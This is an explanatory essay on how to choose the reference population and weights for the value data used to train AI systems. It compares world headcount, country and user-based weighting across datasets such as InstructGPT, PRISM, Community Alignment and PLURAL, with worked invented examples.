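# Choosing the reference population for data that teach AI systems values

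## What it means for a value dataset to be unbiased

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then use a far smaller body of value data to teach it how to act or judge. Value data consists of demonstrations, moral judgements, survey answers and comparisons between responses, in which people show or state how the model ought to behave.

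The people who supply value data (also called annotators, labellers or participants) are few compared with the people who will live with the result. Someone must decide whom those few represent, or leave it to chance. The reference population of a value dataset is the set of people or views that it should mirror, each with a weight, which is a share of influence over the data or the training. A baseline is a rule for choosing the reference population. There are four serious candidates: count everyone in the world equally, count the people who use the system, give equal weight to each moral tradition (a body of ethical teaching and practice, religious or secular, that generations share), or admit only views that are in some sense reasonable. These baselines can give sharply different results for the same data, so calling a dataset "biased" has no definite meaning unless a baseline is named.

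### Demonstrations, judgements and comparisons

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to learn from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 prompts for this purpose to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. One sample request asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Even for a request this innocuous, one labeller might list ways to change jobs while another starts from the family that depends on the salary, and the model learns to imitate whichever answer it is trained on.

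A moral judgement is a verdict, so the annotator only answers a question and does not write any text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what annotators are for, gives the example of whether an output is offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it.

In a response comparison, an annotator picks the best of several replies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One candidate reply mentions the support of the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. Under the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply annotators prefer. They then tune the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If nearly all the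 annotators are secular, the chatbot will tend to console everyone in a secular way, including people who wanted the reply about faith.

### A gap between two sets of weights

Suppose a population divides into groups, and write g for any one of them. Let p_g be the share of group g that answers yes to some question, and w_g the weight of that group, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted share of yes answers is then

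p = Σ_g w_g × p_g

that is, each group's share times its weight, summed over the groups. A dataset has such weights whether or not anybody chose them: a group that supplied 70% of the answers has a weight of 0.7. Write r_g for the weights in the reference population. The bias of the dataset is the gap between the two sets of weights, w_g − r_g for each group, and the effect of that gap on a given question is Σ_g (w_g − r_g) × p_g.

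A dataset might get 70% of its answers from townspeople and 30% from villagers in a country split evenly between the two. If 60% of townspeople and 20% of villagers answer yes to a question, the dataset gives 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48% yes, compared with 40% for the country, a bias of eight percentage points. If the developer instead decides that the dataset should represent the users of an app, 70% of whom live in towns, the same answers are unbiased.

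A difference between a group's share of the dataset and its share of the reference population doesn't distort the result on a question that every group answers alike. If 60% of villagers had also said yes, the figure would be 60% in both the dataset and the country. A table of contributors by age or country can show that a dataset is open to distortion, but whether distortion occurs depends on how much the groups disagree on the question.

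The formula assumes that p_g is right, meaning that the villagers who answered think like the villagers who did not. If they think differently, no choice of weights can correct the error. There is often reason to doubt the assumption. People who sign up for paid online tasks are a convenience sample, recruited because they are easy to reach, and a villager who does such work may have more in common with a townsman who does it than with the neighbours.

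### Four things that "representative" can mean

Makers of datasets often prefer the word "representative" to "unbiased", although it is no more exact. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace more than a century of dispute over the word, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, classify its uses in recent work on AI. Both papers build on the work of the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who catalogued the word's meanings around 1980.

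In the most familiar sense, a dataset is unbiased if it is a miniature of the population, with every group having the same share in both. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer promised an "approximate miniature" when he proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. A miniature can match only the traits that somebody thought to match. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can be true to its population in every respect, since it would have to match every combination of traits as well as every trait. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that researchers who tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, could do so for only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures. A panel that matches the census on age and sex may still match it poorly on religion, the trait that matters for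 the bereavement reply.

Coverage requires every relevant part of the population to appear in the data, but not in proportion to its size. Interviewing 250 people from each of four communities of very different sizes gives good coverage but a poor miniature, because the sample doesn't match the population's proportions. Researchers can achieve both aims if they handle them separately. One American health survey deliberately oversampled Black, Hispanic and young respondents to learn enough about them, which gave it coverage, and then weighted the answers back to population proportions to produce a miniature.

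A case can also represent a group by being typical of it. A developer who asks one imam what Muslims think assumes the imam is typical in this way. But a community that divides evenly on a question has no typical answer, and such questions are the interesting ones for value data.

Another sense of "unbiased" is the absence of selective forces, meaning that nothing in the procedure favoured one sort of person over another. Random selection is the standard way to achieve this, but it guarantees fairness only on average, so a particular sample can still be lopsided. Partly for this reason, the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in a 1934 paper, applied the word "representative" to the sampling method and stopped trying to define a representative sample. Under later theory, people need not even have equal chances of selection, as long as the chances are known and the weights correct for them. A convenience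 sample fails this test even if its totals match a census.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that some authors use the word as praise, without any reasoning to support it.

Zero bias, in the sense of equal weights, comes closest to the idea of a dataset as a miniature of its reference population. If that population is a list of moral traditions that all count the same, a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each tradition is a perfect miniature of it. Someone who takes the population to be people would see the same dataset as mere coverage, because it includes every tradition but not in proportion to its followers.

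### Decisions that come before the data

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that society has no single combined view for an AI system to follow. The result depends on how the designer settles whose views count (standing), how those views are identified (measurement) and how they are combined (aggregation). Baum was responding to a common hope in writing on AI ethics that designers could avoid imposing their own morality by building systems that follow society's combined views.

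People have standing if their values count. Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from the people who ride in it. Everyone else who breathes its exhaust then has no standing. The effect on exhaust is not trivial, since one study he cites found that programming alone changed energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so those users had standing, and they taught it obscenities. Children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15) are a harder case, and Baum also considers future generations, animals and violently antisocial people.

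Measurement is the procedure for finding out what those with standing value. Different procedures can produce different answers for the same person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would learn to hurry if it were trained on her driving, but to save energy if it were trained on her answers to a questionnaire. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which the future is worth nothing.

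For response comparisons, the problem is the limited range of responses annotators can choose from. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and put the same everyday requests to 21 language models. They placed the answers on two scales that political scientists use for the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People in each country spread widely over both scales. The models' English replies clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, where they matched 41% of the human scores. (Another model classified the replies with 80 to 91% accuracy, so the figures are approximate.) When researchers drew four candidate replies from one model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and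 30% a survival-minded one. An annotator who wants a religious consolation but sees four secular ones will pick a secular one, and the dataset will record a secular preference even if the annotators perfectly represent humanity.

As a fairly easy remedy, the team asked a single model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values, and the two figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Aggregation turns many people's values into one guide for the system. Even simple majority voting can produce a cycle, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. How people are grouped also affects their weight. Each American state elects two senators whatever its population, so a resident of a small state has more weight in the Senate than a resident of a large one. In the formula, standing determines who has any weight, aggregation determines how much, and measurement supplies the p_g.

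Baum argues that a designer cannot avoid deciding who should participate by leaving the decision to the participants, because someone has to choose who holds the first vote. He describes the problem as "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the right to vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum grants that a process can widen its membership later, but whether it does so depends on whom the founders let in. Consulting nobody doesn't avoid the problem either, since it leaves the designer as the only person with standing.

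The argument seems right that there is no neutral starting point, but it doesn't show that all starting points are equally arbitrary. A first vote among a thousand randomly chosen people is easier to defend than one among a company's staff. The developer still can't use the data alone to settle the choice, because nobody can judge whether the data came out well without a reference population.

### What the annotators are for

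Baum also asks why anyone would consult society. One reason is fairness, since people should have a say in what affects them. Another is that crowds may be wise, but Baum notes that this reason requires an independent standard of a good result, which the appeal to fairness was meant to avoid. Coyne makes a similar distinction within the practice of RLHF and adds a possibility unrelated to society.

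Designers may use annotators to extend their own judgment. They know what they want but lack the time to judge every case, so they hire people to judge as they would, choosing annotators who agree with them and overruling those who don't. In Coyne's view, complaints that such a group is unrepresentative are misplaced, because one would expect it to resemble the designers.

Annotators may instead supply evidence, and who should supply it depends on what the designers want to learn. If they want to learn a fact that holds whatever people think of it, such as whether a reply would injure someone, Coyne wants a varied group of annotators, because people in different positions foresee different harms. The group doesn't need to match population shares. If the designers want to learn what a community believes, a proportional sample is the natural choice, and the annotators need no special knowledge.

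In the remaining role, authority, annotators are entitled to decide as representatives of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even when they think the decision is wrong. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". Nobody elected it, so its right to decide rests on random selection, resemblance to the public, and the designers' consent to be bound by it. Representativeness is the source of that right, whereas in the other roles it was at most a means to accurate answers. Screening annotators for agreement with the designers destroys the right. Checking how often annotators agree with one another is also inappropriate, because a panel that represents a divided public should itself be divided.

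Annotators work for the designers, who wrote the questions and pay the wages, so one could object that they are not independent. Coyne answers that a company could keep its distance from its annotators, as governments do with the independent agencies they create. Annotators, however, have no means of making the company do so. Coyne worries about developers who say annotators have one role but give them another. A company that presents its annotators as the voice of the public while steering them towards its own views appears to shed responsibility that it still has. He suggests splitting annotation into separate kinds of question and choosing a role for annotators in each.

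The roles alone do not determine a reference population. Authority belongs to a random sample of "the general population", but for a chatbot that people use in a hundred countries, someone must still define whom that phrase includes. Similarly, anyone gathering evidence about a community's beliefs must first specify the community.

### Whom existing datasets mirror

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's labellers in detail, though the model is old by the standards of the field. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. The researchers also scored trial demonstrations, wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labellers who answered a demographic survey, three quarters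 were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. At least 96% of the data was in English.

The paper states that the model follows the preferences of the labellers and, through them, of the researchers, and does not claim that these are the right people to follow. Coyne classifies the project as extension, but thinks the evidence role better fits one part of the selection process, in which candidates were asked which cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech for. The dataset was probably not very biased relative to the researchers' own preferences, although the labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of examples and most comparisons had a single labeller. As a measure of any public's preferences, it relied on 40 people whom the researchers had selected partly for thinking as they did.

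For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had them rate live conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. One US sample and one UK sample match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and each needed at least 300 people. At least 600 of the 1,500 participants, or 40%, therefore came from two countries with roughly 5% of the world's population. For the rest of the world, the team sought broad coverage instead of a census match, setting quotas so that each region would have a similar presence.

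The dataset's coverage is thinner than its number of countries suggests. Of the participants it assigns to the Middle East, 94% are from Israel. All participants speak English, 99% of the texts are in English, and the authors say that the sample leans White, Western and educated.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the make-up of such a panel matters. They let random groups of participants choose a favourite model, then checked how the rest of the sample would have rated it. Among the Americans, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by panels of 100 drawn from everyone. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to do slightly better than mixed panels for the sample as a whole, but worse for the people in it who were not white. A good average score therefore doesn't prove that a panel had the right weights, since it can hide a loss for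 a minority. No model pleased most people, and even the best came out on top in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released alongside their survey, is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons. Its annotators come from the same five countries as the survey, and the team balanced them by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. They are not the 15,000 survey respondents, whom the polling firm YouGov recruited to be nationally representative, so the survey's representativeness does not carry over to the dataset. The five countries, which include India, contain about a quarter of the world's population, but they leave out China and all of Africa. Community Alignment greatly improves measurement by using the more varied sets of replies, but a developer who trains on it also adopts its choice to give standing to people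 from these five countries.

### Four invented communities

Real datasets mix faults of weighting with faults of selection, language and measurement. An invented example can isolate the effect of weighting. In this example, a region has 1,000 people in four communities, and 400 of these people use an AI system.

| Community | People | Users | Moral tradition | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 |
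|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 100 | its own | 80% | 40% |
| B | 300 | 250 | shared with C | 30% | 5% |
| C | 90 | 45 | shared with B | 50% | 10% |
| D | 10 | 5 | its own | 90% | 20% |

Question 1: should adults support their parents at the cost of a career?

Question 2: should people who leave the community's faith lose their jobs?

This example assumes that everybody answers honestly, that the percentages are exact, and that each community's users think like its other members. Community A is the largest, but only one in six of its people uses the system, compared with five in six in B and half in C and D. B and C share a tradition but differ by 20 percentage points on the duty to parents. D is so small that its 90% represents nine people.

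Question 1 asks what a person owes to family, and decent people plainly disagree about it. Question 2, which is different in kind, asks whether a community may punish someone for a change of belief. Those who answer yes are a minority everywhere, but in A they number 240, almost as many people as live in B. The table gives every p_g that the formula needs for both questions, but the weights still have to be chosen.

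## Matching the world's population

The simplest baseline gives every person the same share of the weight. Suppose the invented region with its four communities is the whole world. Each community's weight is then its share of the 1,000 inhabitants: 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.01 for D. On question 1, whether adults should support their parents at the cost of a career, the formula gives

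0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 90 = 62.4% yes

and on question 2, whether people who leave the community's faith should lose their jobs, it gives

0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 26.6% yes

Community A accounts for 480 of the 624 people who say yes to question 1 and 240 of the 266 who say yes to question 2. In community B, 70% say no to question 1, but a system that follows the overall majority would tell everyone, including people in B, to put their parents first.

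### The case for equal shares

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, said that the programmers of an AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He was describing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want if people were wiser and had thought matters through. Baum quotes the remark in discussing procedural justice, alongside the American slogan "no taxation without representation".

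Yudkowsky's remark rules out extra votes only for the programmers. Giving everyone an equal share also requires assuming that nobody else has a claim to extra votes. That assumption seems right for the system Yudkowsky had in mind, which might take over the world and so would affect everyone. It is less obvious for a chatbot that mostly helps Portuguese shopkeepers with their tax returns, because someone could accept the remark and still think the shopkeepers should have more say than people who will never encounter the chatbot.

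Equal shares also have the practical advantage that a developer can't easily adjust them to suit the result, because population figures come from censuses. A developer has far more room to adjust a list of moral traditions or a definition of a reasonable view.

### From a list of people to a set of weights

A survey normally begins with a list of the population. No list of humanity exists, so a world survey is in practice a collection of national surveys. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, observe that the relevant population for a general-purpose language model is "typically ill-defined", since the model's training draws on mixed and often undocumented groups. They work with social surveys instead, because the makers of a survey specify which population it should describe.

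The researchers then choose strata, the groups they sample separately. In a world survey, the first strata are countries, and each country is usually divided further by sex, age, education or region.

Next, researchers allocate respondents to the strata. If they allocate strictly by population, small countries get almost no respondents. A panel of 1,500 allotted by world population in 2018 would have had about 270 members from China and less than one from Uruguay. Researchers therefore often oversample small groups. The World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys on religion, family, work and politics, did this in South Africa in 1981 and 1990. According to early documentation in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), interviewers there questioned about as many white people as Black people, and a weight restored the real proportions.

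Weighting is the last step and involves up to three corrections. The first is a design weight, which the European Social Survey defines as the inverse of a person's chance of selection. If interviewers reached one in 500 town residents and one in 1,000 villagers, each villager's answer counts twice as much as a town resident's. The second corrects any remaining imbalance. In most countries, the early World Values Survey had too many highly educated respondents, so each of them counted for less. The third is a population weight, which is the same for everyone within a country and sets how much that country counts relative to the others.

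### Persons or countries

After the first two corrections, each sample may represent its own country well, but the result for "the world" still depends on whether the units are people or countries.

Survey files include ready-made variables for weighting countries equally or by population. GESIS (2022), a German archive for social-science data, defines an equalising weight as 1000/n, where n is the number of respondents in a country. The World Values Survey uses the same formula, so each of its 1,528 German respondents counts for 0.654, and every country's sample adds up to 1,000. A population weight is a country's population divided by its number of respondents. GESIS advises applying it whenever an analysis combines countries, because otherwise small countries count for too much.

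IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists 3,036 Chinese respondents in the survey's seventh wave, each with a population weight of 458,827. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists 1,000 Uruguayan respondents in the same wave, each with a weight of 3,485. One Chinese answer therefore counts as much as 132 Uruguayan ones. The table below treats six countries as the whole world and compares three sets of weights. The figures for Indonesia, Egypt, Germany and Ukraine come from the corresponding IHSN entries.

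| Country | Respondents | Share with no weights | Share with countries equal | Share by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3,036 | 27.0% | 16.7% | 73.7% |
| Indonesia | 3,200 | 28.4% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Egypt | 1,200 | 10.7% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| Germany | 1,528 | 13.6% | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Ukraine | 1,289 | 11.5% | 16.7% | 2.3% |
| Uruguay | 1,000 | 8.9% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

Without weights, Indonesia counts for more than China only because interviewers questioned more people in Indonesia. A developer who pools the raw answers accepts this imbalance, which is hard to defend.

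The population weights also count children, although the survey interviews only adults. The Chinese weights, for example, add up to 1.393 billion, the country's entire population. An adult's answers therefore count for more in a country with many children than in an ageing one. The European Values Study, the survey's sister programme, instead uses the size of the population it targets, so children do not add to the adults' weight.

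Sources differ on whether to weight countries by population. AmericasBarometer (2025), which documents a survey of the Americas, says that its analyses typically treat every country's study as an equal unit. QoG's *Population Weight*, from a research institute in Gothenburg, says that comparing one country's average with another's needs no population weight, but averaging over everyone does. A training set that pools answers from many countries is closer to an average over everyone, so it needs population weights if its maker means to count each person equally.

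Weighting countries equally has some merit, because each has its own laws and institutions, and equal weights prevent the two most populous countries from settling every question. But if Uruguay and China count equally, each Uruguayan gets 400 times the weight of each Chinese person, and Yudkowsky's remark rules out larger votes of that sort. The better defence is that researchers who want to know how varied human values are would probably learn more from the first hundred interviews in an unstudied country than from another hundred in China. A developer could accept this argument when choosing whom to interview and still weight the answers by population.

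Allocating seats in an assembly by population raises the same difficulty. In 2018, a 100-seat assembly would have had 18 seats for China, about one each for Egypt and Germany, and a twentieth of a seat for Uruguay. A lottery could give every Uruguayan the same chance of a seat as every Chinese person, but most assemblies chosen this way would have no Uruguayan members.

The choice of unit hardly matters on some questions. If the four invented communities count equally, question 1 gets 62.5% yes, almost the same as the headcount. Question 2 gets 18.8% yes, about eight points below the headcount, because community A is both the largest and the most in favour.

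Weighting countries by population can change a survey's result. Pew Research Center (2010) asked people in 22 countries whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Majorities in 11 of the 22 countries rejected the idea, so counting by country gives a tie or close to it. Weighting each country's majority view by its population gives a clear yes, because most respondents agreed in both China and India, which together had about 2.5 billion inhabitants, more than the other 20 countries combined. Most respondents in Nigeria, South Korea and Egypt also agreed.

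This tally treats each country as unanimous, which is cruder than applying the formula to the percentages. Our World in Data's *Share who agree with the statement 'when jobs are scarce, men should…'* (2018) notes that the Chinese and Indian samples were not national, yet a count by persons puts more than half of its weight on them.

### PLURAL

Survey answers are of little direct use for training a chatbot because it learns from conversations. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converts them into response comparisons. The answers come from the joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022.

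The team sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as attending worship. The distinction was not always clear, and two coders working separately agreed on about 80% of the groups.

The first release includes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to each country's mix of sex, age and education. In 10,000 simulated draws per country, which tested only demographics, samples of this size nearly always came close to the national mix. On a question that divides a country evenly, a random sample of 100 can miss the true figure by ten percentage points, and matching on these traits helps only as far as they predict the answer.

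A language model then wrote the comparisons in two stages. In the first it received one respondent's demographic details, a group of questions and the respondent's answers. From these it composed five triplets, each with a request for advice, a reply that the respondent should prefer and a reply that the respondent should reject. In the second stage a model expanded the terse replies into the fuller style of a chatbot. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against it. The paper gives the total as roughly 500,000 triplets. (Five triplets for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000, so the round figure looks generous.)

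No respondent saw these replies, so their accuracy depends on whether the model inferred the preferences correctly. The team read 50 triplets and judged 98% faithful to the survey answers, though a few had odd details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan. A simple classifier choosing among five countries identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance. The spread of views within each country was also nearly the same in the replies as in the survey.

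To see whether a model could learn these values, the team tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Each copy then answered 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. The team compared these scores with those from GLOBE, an older study that scored societies on the same dimensions.

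Tuning brought the copies closer to their countries, cutting the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the model which country the user came from cut the error by only 1.4 to 6.3%, too little to distinguish from chance. Training on invented Indian personas cut it by 7%, while the same amount of data from real survey answers cut it by 18%, so the real answers account for some of the improvement.

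These gains are modest. The Indian copy's average error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, which is still large on a seven-point scale. The team also tested two models from another family, Qwen, on Brazil only and without adjusting the training settings, and error fell by 6.7% and 6.0%. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, GLOBE surveyed middle managers, so the test compares the Indian copy with Indian middle managers, not with Indians in general.

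The team also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of choosing the tuned copy over the original model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. When the tuned copy was compared with a model trained on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset of Zhang and colleagues, the estimates were 62% in India and 52% in Brazil, roughly a tie. In India and Brazil, the evaluators were mostly young men. The team chose the test's 36 dilemmas because the models differed most on them, so the test shows that people notice the difference where it is large but is weaker evidence about everyday use.

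The most worrying result for anyone choosing a baseline is that the five tuned copies differed much less than the five countries. On GLOBE, the countries lie an average of 0.494 points apart, while the copies lay only 0.089 apart, about 18% of that distance. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the preferred replies, kept 23% of the distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The training method thus removed most of the variation that the dataset had preserved, so a developer could weight every country perfectly and still get much the same model.

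PLURAL is representative within countries but not across them, because each of its 20 countries supplies 100 respondents regardless of population. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so one Icelander has the weight of more than 3,000 Indians. China and India together have over 70% of the 20 countries' population but only 10% of the respondents. This did no harm in the experiments, since each copy of the model learned from one country alone, but it would matter to a developer who trained one model on the whole release. The developer could weight the responses by population, but the 200 respondents from China and India would then carry over 70% of the weight.

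Agarwal and colleagues reproduce whatever their respondents said. If someone said that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to jobs than women, the pipeline writes replies that argue for it. They say that they do not impose their own values and leave such conflicts to others. On gender equality, however, the tuned copies moved very little on average. They suggest that the original model's safety training may have counteracted tuning towards replies that favour unequal rights. If so, the tuned copies' replies on gender equality still reflect the values of the developers who did the safety training, whatever the respondents answered. Whether a developer should keep intolerant answers is a separate question, and the aim of matching the population gives no grounds for dropping them.

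### Missing countries and guarded answers

Even the largest survey leaves many people out. *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (World Values Survey, 2024) describes a data file covering 92 countries and territories, and World Values Survey reports that the two programmes have together reached 115 since 1981. The United Nations has 193 members. Weighting cannot represent a country with no respondents. That country's share passes to the countries that do have respondents, which amounts to assuming that its people would have answered like the average of everyone else.

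Samples can have the same gap on a smaller scale. PLURAL covers 20 countries, most of them chosen to balance the groups on a well-known map of world cultures. Its "African-Islamic" group consists of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe, so the release has no Arab country and only one African country. Including only a few people from a country helps little. According to the PLURAL paper, PRISM, a dataset of conversations collected by Kirk and colleagues, includes nine people from India. If PRISM were weighted to the world's population, those nine people would account for about 18% of the total.

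Population weights also magnify the effect of dishonest answers in populous countries. Interviewers for these surveys generally ask questions face to face, and people whose government punishes dissent have good reason to give a stranger the approved answer. If a tenth of Chinese respondents said yes to a question when they meant no, the share of yes answers worldwide would rise by 1.8 percentage points, because China has about 18% of the world's people. The same behaviour in Uruguay would raise it by less than a hundredth of a point. PLURAL may be less affected than the full survey because its filter removed questions where an honest answer could be dangerous, such as the one about fair elections. But honest answers about religion or obedience can be dangerous too.

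A government that controls the schools and the press may also change what people sincerely believe. A sample that matches the world's population gives those beliefs full weight. Discounting them would require deciding which people had formed their values freely, and that would be disputed for most societies.

### Majorities, and questions that concern only some people

Equal shares protect a minority's place in the dataset but not its influence on the model. If 60% of comparisons favour one kind of reply and 40% favour another, a model that has had ordinary preference training may give the more popular kind to all users nearly every time. Baum warns that a strict rule of one individual, one vote can lead to a tyranny of the majority.

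Agarwal and colleagues used national averages as the target for each tuned copy, although they note that this is only one way to represent a population. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony and unity, but that individual expression mattered more to them personally. A copy that perfectly matched the Japanese average would serve this person badly, and one that matched a world average would serve most people badly.

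Equal shares are also hard to defend when a question concerns some people far more than others. In one PLURAL scenario, a Zimbabwean whose elderly parents depend on help with the family land asks whether caring for them may come before military service. Zimbabweans are about 0.2% of the world's population, so in a headcount, people who will never face that choice would decide the answer.

In a passage that Baum quotes, Yudkowsky suggests that a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. If each group's size is multiplied by the strength of its preference, the smaller group wins when its members care more than six times as much. But this requires measuring how much people care on a scale that is the same for everyone. Baum points out that many people hold protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. Suppose one person thinks heavy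 pollution is absolutely wrong and another thinks it is absolutely wrong to restrict how people drive. Both preferences then have infinite strength, and the designer must either cap them, which distorts both views, or find some other way to decide.

A developer could instead count only the people a question concerns and weight them equally. For the Zimbabwean's question, those people might be all Zimbabweans, only those liable for service, or those liable and their parents. On question 2 of the invented example, people would disagree about whom the question concerns. Someone who has left the faith would say that her job is her own affair, while the 240 people in A who want her dismissed would say that her leaving concerns them all.

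## Matching the people who use the system

Instead of everyone in the invented region, a developer can count only the 400 people who use the system. Community A has 60% of the inhabitants but only 100 users, so its weight falls to 0.25. B's weight rises to 0.625, C's is 0.1125 and D's is 0.0125. On question 1, about supporting parents, the formula gives

0.25 × 80 + 0.625 × 30 + 0.1125 × 50 + 0.0125 × 90 = 45.5% yes

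and on question 2, about dismissing people who leave the faith, it gives

0.25 × 40 + 0.625 × 5 + 0.1125 × 10 + 0.0125 × 20 = 14.5% yes

The headcount of the whole region gave 62.4% and 26.6%. The majority on question 1 has reversed, although nobody changed their mind, because only 80 of the 480 people in A who say yes use the system. Support for the dismissals has nearly halved for the same reason. A developer who welcomes that second result shouldn't assume that this baseline generally produces more tolerant results, because the figure would have gone up if A's people had been the keen users.

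### Why users might come first

Users live with the consequences of the system's answers. Someone who asks a chatbot how to talk to a dying parent will act on the reply and know afterwards whether it helped. Users are therefore well placed to judge the answers. They also have some claim to decide what values the system learns, much as a club's members have a better claim than strangers to set its rules.

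Users are also easy to reach. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes inviting everyone with an account on the company's chatbot, Claude, to an interview conducted by Claude. In one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries, speaking 70 languages, accepted. That is more than 50 times as many as took part in PRISM. But Anthropic's interviewees chose themselves, so even a sample this large may not match Claude's users as a whole.

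A product made for one community has no obvious need to reflect the values of the whole world. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that developers always tune a model towards some particular group, and that calling the result universal hides which group it was. They want developers to state what the model is for and whom it serves. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps voters compare parties before an election. Its developers should presumably consult that country's voters, and other people's opinions on how it should describe the parties seem irrelevant.

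Companies may still limit how far a local product can follow local values. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* allows local versions of its models to differ in language or tone but not in the substance or balance of the facts.

The argument becomes weaker as a product becomes more general. Unlike a country's voters, who share an election, the users of a general chatbot may have nothing in common except an account with the same company.

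### Users, messages and revenue

A developer who weights by users has to decide what to count. Counting each user once gives them all equal weight. Counting messages gives a person who sends fifty a day fifty times the weight of a person who sends one. A developer who trains on ratings drawn at random from everyday conversations gets roughly this weighting without choosing it. Counting revenue gives weight only to people who bring in money.

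Suppose each user in community B sends twice as many messages as a user anywhere else, and 50 users pay the same price for a subscription, 45 in B and five in A.

| One share for each | A | B | C | D | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitant | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 62.4% | 26.6% |
| User | 25% | 62.5% | 11.25% | 1.25% | 45.5% | 14.5% |
| Message | 15.4% | 76.9% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 39.5% | 10.8% |
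| Subscription | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 8.5% |

Revenue weighting has a rationale, though few people would defend it as fair. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that markets work this way, and that what people will pay gives some idea of how much they care. He adds that inequality distorts this measure, since a rich person may pay a lot for something that hardly matters to them. Thrive Agency's *ChatGPT usage stats*, a marketing firm's compilation for 2026, lists more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and more than 50 million paying consumers. Weighting by consumer subscriptions would give about 94% of users no weight.

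### Who uses the large chatbots

About 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study based on OpenAI's own records. Early in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive said India had 100 million weekly users. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* gives a worldwide total of about 800 million, which makes India's share 12.5%, or 11% if the total had already reached 900 million. The United States has more users than India. Its users send more than 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily messages, according to *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a page by the software vendor Superlines that cites OpenAI's disclosures.

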